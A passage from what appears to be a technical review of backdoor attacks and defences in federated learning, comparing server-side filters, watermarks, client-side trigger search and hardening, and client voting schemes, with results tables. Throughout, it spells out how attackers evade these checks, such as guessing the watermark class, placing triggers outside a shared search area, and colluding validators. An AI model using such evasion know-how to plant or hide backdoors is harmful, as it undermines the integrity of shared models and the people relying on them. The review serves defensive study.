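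Neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to some class with great confidence, which weakens this test. An honest client's model may put nearly all the handwritten characters in one class, making the client look malicious. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured false positive rates of between 23% and 58% for BackdoorIndicator on three datasets. It also found that BackdoorIndicator's random labels made the problem worse, since similar characters could get different labels and the favoured class changed from round to round.

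Detection also depends on when the attack starts. Dai and colleagues started an attack early in training, when the model was still changing quickly. BackdoorIndicator missed many of the first malicious updates, and attack success rose to 40% before detection became reliable.

Li and colleagues' defence, Coward, reverses the test. It relies on their finding that when two backdoors lead to different classes, training the second tends to erase the first. The server plants its own backdoor, called a watermark, by teaching the model to assign a chosen class to unrelated images with a certain trigger. It also assigns fixed labels to unrelated images without the trigger, which makes the model's answers more stable. Honest clients mostly preserve the watermark, while malicious clients overwrite it. The server rejects any client whose model puts fewer than 5% of the watermarked images in the chosen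 class.

The server now looks for a missing response to its own trigger, so an honest model's strong preference for some class does less harm. Li and colleagues used 1,000 unrelated images and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The table gives their results for the most heterogeneous data, listing the share of malicious updates caught, then the share of honest updates wrongly flagged.

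| Dataset | FLAME | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.0% / 37.5% | 93.0% / 31.0% | 99.0% / 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.0% / 32.8% | 76.0% / 43.6% | 98.0% / 8.6% |
| Handwritten characters | 9.0% / 32.1% | 96.0% / 45.6% | 98.0% / 8.3% |

Main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about one percentage point lower with Coward than with most of the other defences. Even random noise worked as the unrelated data, though it raised the false positive rate in one CIFAR-10 test from 7.3% to 12.7%.

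These results may slightly overstate how well the method works. When Li and colleagues varied the class they used for the watermark, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 4.0% to 17.8%, and their default class had the lowest rate. A server operator could not easily find the best class in advance, because they don't know which clients are honest. The attacks also began only after 1,000 rounds of training, so the tests do not cover the early period when BackdoorIndicator performed poorly.

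A more basic weakness of the watermark is that the server sends it to every client in the global model. Li and colleagues tested attackers who tried to preserve it by guessing its class. When the attackers changed their guess every round, the share of malicious updates caught fell from 100% to 62.5%. Attack success in the global model rose only from 10.1% to 22.9%, because training for two classes weakened the attackers' own backdoor.

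But an attacker whose backdoor targeted the same class as the watermark would not face that conflict. The principle behind BackdoorIndicator implies that training the backdoor should then help preserve the watermark, so the client would pass. Li and colleagues varied the watermark's class across the nine other classes but never tested the attacker's. An attacker guessing at random would have a one-in-ten chance of choosing the watermark's class, and one who could infer it from the global model would have a better chance.

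### Making backdoors harder to learn

TrojanDam, the defence by Dai and colleagues, tries to weaken backdoors without identifying malicious clients. They argue that backdoors take hold mainly in parts of the network that honest training hardly changes, because honest updates there do little to counteract them. Before each round, the server trains those parts on unrelated images with random labels. Honest clients start from the altered model, so their updates should cancel more of the backdoor during averaging.

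The server gives 800 unrelated images new labels and fresh noise every round. It labels another 300 with the global model's predictions and uses them as a stand-in for the clients' data. Comparing the two sets helps the server find the parts of the network that matter least for the main task, and it changes only about 15% of the weights. It also clips the clients' updates.

The 600-round attack succeeded 76.2% of the time against FLTrust, 46.6% against BackdoorIndicator and 10.0% against TrojanDam. TrojanDam also cut the success rate of a semantic backdoor, triggered by cars in front of striped walls, from 64.4% to 14.9%. It was less effective against triggers optimised for the global model, one of which still worked 36.0% of the time after 100 rounds. Attackers who knew the method and avoided the parts of the network it protects succeeded 19.7% of the time.

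TrojanDam delays a backdoor more than it prevents one. Attack success stayed below 35% for 588 rounds with 200 unrelated images, and for 2,104 rounds with 800. The larger set reduced main-task accuracy to 86.7%, compared with 90.2% without an attack. That loss may be acceptable for a model that finishes training after 1,000 rounds, but an attacker has more time to succeed against a keyboard model that keeps learning.

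The type of unrelated data also matters. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 22.6% of the time when the server used photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The rate was 55.7% with random noise and 65.0% with handwritten characters. Dai and colleagues attribute the lower rate with photographs to their richer visual detail. A server for medical scans might therefore need other scans, which are harder to get than everyday photographs.

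### Where clean data could come from

For phones, the operator can ask its own staff to create clean data. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google employees typing on Gboard for next-word prediction. A hundred examples would be easy to collect this way. But employees of a technology company may not write like the keyboard's other users, many of whom use different languages or slang. Their data could therefore favour clients who write like the staff.

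Cao and colleagues tested how much imbalance FLTrust can tolerate by taking more of the clean examples from one class. In a balanced CIFAR-10 sample, each class makes up 10%. The table shows the share of ordinary images the model misclassified, without an attack and with attackers who knew the defence and tried to reduce overall accuracy.

| Share of clean examples from one class | Error without an attack | Error with informed attackers |
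|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust worked well when the classes in the server's clean dataset were moderately imbalanced. With severe imbalance, the defence pushed the model's error rate to 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes, even without an attack. The tests varied only how common each class was, and did not cover clean examples that looked different from the clients' data, such as scans from another make of machine.

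In medicine, a trusted hospital could supply the clean data or run the server itself. *Hammer and Anvil* suggests an arrangement like this, in which the server acts as a trusted client with its own data. The hospital would know where its records came from, and its specialists could check the labels. But its patients and equipment might differ from those of the other hospitals, and federated training is useful partly because no single hospital has a representative sample.

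FLTrust did well on one medical task, classifying tissue images from colorectal cancer patients. The enlarging attack succeeded 3% of the time against it, compared with 20% against plain averaging. However, Cao and colleagues took the 100 clean images at random from the same pool as the clients' data, which a real server could not do without asking every hospital for some of its records. When 60% of the clean images came from one class, informed attackers raised the error rate on ordinary images from 13% to 89%.

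*Hammer and Anvil* also suggests using public datasets and data from users who agree to share them. Public data don't have to be collected from clients, but they may not match the task well, and Cao and colleagues warn that an attacker could have poisoned examples taken from the internet. Volunteers' data would match better, but some volunteers could be attackers.

The server could at least inspect volunteered data. That would help more with medical scans, where a specialist could spot a wrong label, than with typed text, which has no labels to check.

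## Does moving the checks to the clients remove the limits?

Clients have labelled examples of the task, which the server lacks. A hospital, for example, can run the global model on its own scans and compare the answers with its doctors' diagnoses. Together, the clients hold the whole training set, including the rare data that a small clean sample on the server would probably miss.

Like the server, an honest client doesn't know the trigger, and it usually has no images that contain it, so a backdoored model would pass a test on the client's ordinary images. Client-side defences therefore have clients search for possible triggers, train the model to resist them, or look for side effects that a backdoor has on ordinary inputs. In some designs clients also vote on what to accept, and some of the voters may be attackers.

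### Searching for triggers and patching the model

Molina-Coronado objected that servers can't confirm attacks and that they give attackers useful information, then proposed a defence that starts with a search by each honest client. In every round, the client looks for a trigger, a small change to an image that makes the global model move it from one class to another. The search is much like the one in Neural Cleanse, but it treats each source class separately. The paper's formula also includes the model's error on unaltered images, but changing the trigger cannot affect that error, so the term makes no difference to the search.

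Ten classes give 90 pairs of source and target, and a hundred give 9,900. To save time, a client keeps only the most promising target for each source class, which leaves ten or a hundred searches. This may save less time than expected, because finding the most promising target seems to require at least a rough trigger for every pair.

Clients patch the model after the last round. If a client has found that a small mark makes the model classify 7s as 0s, it adds the mark to its own images of 7s, keeps the label "7", and trains the model on these images together with unaltered ones. The model learns to ignore the mark. Clients do not share the marks they find.

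The paper doesn't make clear what happens to the patched copies. If the server averaged them, malicious clients could contribute to that average too. If each client kept its own copy, anyone who joined later would get the unpatched model.

Molina-Coronado tested the defence on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Training lasted 50 rounds, 40% of the clients were malicious, and the server picked between 60% and 90% of all clients in each round. The table shows the success rates of three attacks on the digits. Model replacement greatly enlarges the malicious update, the split-trigger attack divides the trigger among several clients, and Neurotoxin changes weights that honest clients rarely change. LFighter, a server-side defence, sorts updates into two groups and discards the denser one.

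| Data and attack | No defence | FLAME | LFighter | Client-side patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar: model replacement | 98.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Similar: split trigger | 98.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Similar: Neurotoxin | 10.2% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Heterogeneous: model replacement | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 6.4% |
| Heterogeneous: split trigger | 99.2% | 0% | 99.0% | 4.2% |
| Heterogeneous: Neurotoxin | 83.6% | 98.1% | 0% | 0% |

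When clients had similar data, the server-only defence LFighter cut every attack's success rate to 0% on both datasets, slightly better than patching. The paper's best evidence for moving the defence to the clients comes from heterogeneous data, where LFighter failed against two of the three attacks on the digit dataset and all three on the clothing dataset, while patching held every success rate to 6.4% or less.

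However, the tests with similar data used 100 clients and those with heterogeneous data used only 20, so heterogeneity may not explain all of LFighter's collapse. With similar data, Neurotoxin barely worked even without a defence (10.2% on digits and 1.6% on clothing), so stopping it there is weak evidence that a defence works. In one table, the results for RoseAgg, another server-side defence, are identical in every column to those for no defence, which looks like a copying error.

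The paper concludes that patching keeps attack success below 3%, but its tables include rates of 3.9%, 4.2% and 6.4%. The claim holds for the average over all twelve tests, which is 1.6%. Patching also reduced main-task accuracy, for example from 97.8% without a defence to 95.4% on heterogeneous digits under model replacement.

More seriously, none of the attackers adapted to the patching. The search favours small changes, so an attacker who knew about it could try a trigger spread faintly over the whole image, or a semantic trigger such as green cars. Data from real clients let the search run on suitable images, but the search still assumes the trigger is small.

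### Hardening the model in every round

Molina-Coronado describes this defence as the first client-side one to use adversarial learning against backdoors in federated learning, but two years earlier *FLIP* already had clients search for triggers and train against the ones they found. Clients do this in every round they join, so their updates counteract malicious ones during training. A client searches only from classes for which it has more than five images. After training, *FLIP* also rejects predictions whose confidence is below a threshold.

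One experiment tested how much the defence gains from finding the right trigger. Without a defence, an attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 80.5% of the time. When honest clients trained against random patterns, it succeeded about 81% of the time. Training against the patterns the clients had found cut the success rate to 7.8%, and training against the true trigger would have cut it to 2.6%.

In that experiment each attacker took part in only one round, and several server-side rules did as well or better. FoolsGold, for instance, held attack success to 3.7%. The clients' data made more difference when four of the ten clients in every round were malicious. Attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed at 78.3% with FoolsGold and 68.7% with FLTrust, even though FLTrust had 100 clean examples. Krum held it to 18.8%, but main-task accuracy fell to 40.3%. The table shows what each part of *FLIP* contributed in the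 same test.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 77.8% |
| Confidence threshold only | 83.1% | 72.9% |
| Hardening only | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Both | 22.9% | 71.3% |

With hardening alone, the backdoor still worked half the time. But hardening also lowered the model's confidence on trigger images, so the threshold caught many of them. Refusing to answer is reasonable in a hospital where a doctor can look at the scan, but less so in a car approaching a stop sign.

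The defence also comes with a proof for a single-layer model in a federation of one honest and one malicious client. If the honest client finds a trigger close enough to the real one, hardening will not reduce the model's total error on trigger images, compared with training without it. This guarantee is limited because the error could stay the same and the backdoor could still work.

*FLIP* tested informed attackers, who ran the same search as the honest clients and trained their own models on the patterns they found. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded only 14.0% of the time, but it lowered main-task accuracy to 60.1%.

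A later attack, A3FL, did much better against *FLIP*. Its attackers optimise the trigger during training. In tests reported in *FedBAP* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), it succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 with only 10% of clients malicious. Moving a defence to the clients evidently doesn't protect it from attacks its designers had not seen.

In Yan and colleagues' own defence, the clients first agree on where a trigger might be. Each client searches for the smallest area where changes can make the model assign images to some class. The server averages these areas and keeps every pixel with an average of at least one half. Each client then designs its own pattern for the shared area to disturb the model's internal representation of the image as much as possible, and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. The server makes this training stronger when clients report that the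 model has adapted to the patterns.

This held A3FL to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and raised main-task accuracy from 86.2% to 89.3%. (The reductions of more than 97% reported in the abstract are measured against *FLIP*, not an undefended model.) The strength of the training had to suit the attack, but real clients wouldn't know which attack they faced. In tests with 40% malicious clients, A3FL's backdoor returned unless Yan and colleagues tripled one of the defence's settings, and raising it further reduced accuracy.

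The shared area also gives attackers information that Molina-Coronado's clients would keep private. Every client, including the malicious ones, needs to know the area, and the clients choose it only once, when the defence starts, so an attacker could move the trigger outside it.

Other client-side methods work without looking for triggers. In *FL-WBC* (2021), clients counteract an attack that has already got past the server's defences and into the global model. Zhu, Roos and Chen (2023) found in *LeadFL* that attackers can get past existing server-side defences by arriving in bursts, which can happen by chance. If 20% of all clients are malicious and the server picks ten per round, a round has two attackers on average, but about 3% of rounds have five or more. In the LeadFL defence, clients add a term to their training that involves the Hessian, which describes how a model's gradient changes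 as its weights change. The researchers designed it to complement server-side defences.

### Voting on the new global model

Clients can also judge a model without changing how they train. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), ten randomly chosen clients voted on the global model after each round. If enough voted against it, the server went back to the previous model.

Each validator measures how often the model misclassifies images of each class, and how often it wrongly assigns other images to that class. It then compares the latest change in these error rates with the changes between earlier models. A new backdoor may change the error rates for one or two classes much more than a normal round of training does. If a model that labels cars in front of striped walls as birds also starts to mistake a few ordinary cars for birds, a validator with enough pictures of cars may notice.

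The validators need to see only the global model, so this defence works with secure aggregation. They also don't need examples of the trigger, and none of them had any in the tests.

Andreina and colleagues ran the same check on the server alone, on clients alone, and on both. On CIFAR-10, where the server held 1% to 10% of the data, all three versions caught every attack when they compared the new model with about 20 earlier ones. But the server alone wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds, compared with 2% to 3% for the clients. When attackers tuned the backdoor until it passed the check on their own data, the server alone missed a third of the attacks in two of three settings. The server and clients together missed none. An attacker can't predict how the model will behave on other clients' images because it can only test an update on its own.

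This is the most direct evidence that clients' data improve on what a server can do, because the check stayed the same. The attacks were fairly easy to notice, though, since one client replaced the whole global model in a single round. The length of the history also mattered, as the vote missed every attack on a collection of handwritten characters when validators looked back over only ten models.

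Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), who proposed a rival defence in *CrowdGuard*, tested the vote against attackers who trained their updates to stay close to honest ones. The backdoor's success rate reached 80%. They argue that a well-made backdoor doesn't change the model's answers to ordinary images, so validators who check only those answers can't detect it.

Rejecting a whole round is also wasteful. If 10% of clients were malicious and each round used ten clients chosen at random, about 65% of rounds would include at least one attacker. The server would discard all of those rounds if every attack led to a rejection. Under secure aggregation, it wouldn't know which clients to exclude next time.

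### How many liars overturn a vote?

A malicious validator can vote to accept a poisoned model or to reject a clean one. The server protects against this with a quorum, the number of votes needed to reject a model.

Suppose there are ten validators, the quorum for rejecting a model is five votes, and every honest validator recognises a poisoned model. With four liars, the six honest votes are enough to reject a poisoned model, and the four dishonest votes are too few to reject a clean one. A fifth liar would let the attackers block every clean model, and a sixth would let them get poisoned models through as well.

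In practice, some honest validators will miss the attack because they have too few relevant images. In the tests with informed attackers, up to half of the validators missed it. The table shows what happens in that case, assuming honest validators never reject a clean model by mistake.

| Liars among ten validators | Honest votes against a poisoned model | Quorum of five | Quorum of three |
|---|---|---|---|
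| 0 | 5 | Both verdicts correct | Both verdicts correct |
| 2 | 4 | Poisoned model passes | Both verdicts correct |
| 4 | 3 | Poisoned model passes | Liars can block clean models |

With a quorum of five, two liars out of ten are enough to save a poisoned model. A lower quorum fixes that but makes it easier to block clean models. In general, some quorum can work only if the liars are fewer than the honest validators who recognise the attack. If a share ρ of honest validators miss it, and n is the number of validators, this means

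liars < (1 − ρ) × n / (2 − ρ)

For ten validators and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 3.33. Andreina and colleagues also give a stricter rule that accounts for honest validators who wrongly reject clean models. If half the honest validators wrongly reject clean models and half wrongly accept poisoned ones, no quorum satisfies this rule even when no validator lies, because a clean model would get as many votes against it as a poisoned one.

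The risk that malicious validators block a clean model depends on how common attackers are. If 20% of clients were malicious, ten randomly chosen validators would include at least three attackers in about 32% of rounds, enough to block a clean model under a quorum of three. If 1% were malicious, this would happen about once in 9,000 rounds. Voting therefore suits large phone networks in this respect. But if three of twelve hospitals were malicious, a random panel of ten would include all three about 55% of the time.

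### Checking one another's models

CrowdGuard, a defence by Rieger and colleagues, has clients vote on each client's model separately, so the server can drop only the malicious ones. The server sends every client the models that the others trained. Each client runs its own images through them and records the output of every layer. It compares these outputs with those of the global model, using its own model to judge how much honest training changes them. The client then uses statistical tests to look for models that stand out. If it finds any, it splits the models into two groups, rejects the smaller one, and repeats the tests on the rest.

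The idea is that a backdoor must change how some neurons inside the network behave, even if the final answers to ordinary images stay the same. An attacker can try to hide those changes on its own images, but it doesn't have the images that the other clients will use to test its model.

The server then has to combine the votes, and a simple majority would be fragile when almost half the clients lie. If 49 of 100 clients lie, one honest client's mistake in favour of a malicious model would split the vote 50 to 50, leaving no majority against it. CrowdGuard instead treats each client's votes on all the models as one ballot. It sorts the ballots into two groups by similarity, discards the smaller group, and adopts the most common ballot in the larger one. The method still needs an honest majority, but liars who all vote for their accomplices end up together in the smaller group, and one honest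 client's mistake about one model no longer decides the outcome.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, CrowdGuard caught every malicious model and rejected no honest ones. The tests usually had 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The results held even when each client had pictures of only one class, which would make most server-side filters reject honest clients. The only exception was the first round of training from random weights, when CrowdGuard accepted every model, but the backdoor did not work.

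Results this clean warrant caution because they come from two small datasets and from attackers the designers chose. The designers did include attackers who tried to imitate the internal behaviour of an honest model, which is a fairly demanding test. But MARS, which runs on the server, also had perfect detection until its designers found an attack that evaded it.

Participants can check one another without a server. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) studies decentralised learning, in which each participant trains a model, sends it to a few neighbours, and averages the models it receives. In the paper's defence, ARGUS, each participant uses its own images to search every incoming model for a trigger. A participant that finds one asks the sender's other neighbours what they found.

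This second step addresses false alarms caused by heterogeneous data. Suppose a participant has mostly pictures of cats. Its honest model will lean towards "cat", which may look like a backdoor to a neighbour with few cats. But neighbours who raise this false alarm tend to recover different, random-looking patterns, because each searched with different images. If the backdoor is real, neighbours tend to recover similar patterns in the same place. ARGUS rejects a model only if enough neighbours report a similar pattern.

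Most tests used 16 participants with three neighbours each, two of them attackers. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced attack success from 72.4% to 1.7%, and from 78.0% to 6.9% when the data were more heterogeneous. With the more heterogeneous data, participants who relied only on their own search rejected 82% of the models they received. Asking their neighbours reduced this to 14%, about the same rate as for a defence given the attackers' identities.

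The neighbours can lie here too. An attacker can shield an accomplice by reporting that its model looks clean, or try to frame an honest participant by confirming a false alarm. Suppose the sender has three neighbours and one raises the alarm. If rejection requires one confirmation, a single liar can frame the sender, provided it can guess a pattern similar to the false one. If rejection requires two, a single liar can shield an attacker by staying silent. Biswas and colleagues therefore assume that every participant has more honest neighbours than the number of confirmations required. In the tests, attackers shielded one another, but they tried to frame honest participants only by sending random patterns, which would rarely match.

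ARGUS looks for small patches, as the searches by Molina-Coronado and *FLIP* do. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover semantic triggers. CrowdGuard and the vote by Andreina and colleagues detected one semantic trigger, cars in front of striped walls, because they look for a backdoor's side effects instead of reconstructing its trigger.

### The work that clients take on

These defences give clients extra work in every round, which a server-side filter does not. In a CrowdGuard test on a server-class machine with a small image model, checking 20 models took each client 29.5 seconds inside protected hardware, or 12.8 seconds on a graphics processor without that protection. The number of checks also grows with the square of the number of clients, because each client checks every other client's model. Twenty clients need 380 checks per round, and 1,000 would need almost a million.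 Rieger and colleagues designed the system mainly for groups of institutions. They suggest that a larger federation could use a sample of clients as validators, though the sample might contain a dishonest majority.

Voting on the global model needs fewer checks, but validators must download more data. Each one downloads the new model and about 20 earlier ones. In the tests by Andreina and colleagues, the models were about 10 MB each, so the download came to some 200 MB. They estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 MB. For a language model of several gigabytes, the earlier models alone could fill a phone's storage.

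Sending that history also makes one of the server's problems worse. A phone that takes part once in 800 rounds normally receives isolated copies of the global model. As a validator, it would receive about 20 consecutive copies, which an attacker needs to estimate the average honest update or look for other clients' training text.

### Seeing other clients' models

The privacy risk is greatest when clients inspect one another's models, because each model can reveal the data it was trained on. CrowdGuard keeps the models inside protected hardware on the clients' machines, where the machines' owners can't read them. Clients verify the server's program before they send it anything. But the hardware can't verify that a client's images are real, so a malicious client can still control its votes by supplying false data. Rieger and colleagues don't analyse attacks on the hardware itself.

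In decentralised learning, participants send their models directly to their neighbours whether or not they run a defence. An attacker therefore sees several individual honest models in every round, whereas in ordinary federated learning it would see only their average.

Methods in which clients only retrain the model avoid this drawback, because each client uses its own images and the global model it would have received anyway. They also don't depend on votes, so a malicious client can refuse to harden or patch its own copy but can't stop an honest client from doing so.

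### When clients with rare data lose the vote

Client voting can fail on rare data in the same way as server-side filtering. In the tests with Southwest Airlines planes, only ten honest clients out of 200 had correctly labelled pictures of these planes. Those ten could have recognised the backdoor immediately by running the global model on their own pictures. But a random panel of ten validators would include at least three of these clients in fewer than 1% of rounds. Even if three votes were enough to reject the model, they would usually be unable to block it, unless the backdoor also disturbed images that other validators had.

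Combining whole ballots has a similar effect. If only the clients with Southwest planes voted against the attacker's model, CrowdGuard would treat their ballots as the minority and discard them. A server could let any single client with evidence veto a model, but a malicious client could then falsely claim to have evidence, and the server couldn't inspect the photographs to check.

An outvoted client can still train its own copy of the model on its correctly labelled pictures of planes before using it. That would protect the few clients who have such pictures but leave the backdoor in place for everyone else.
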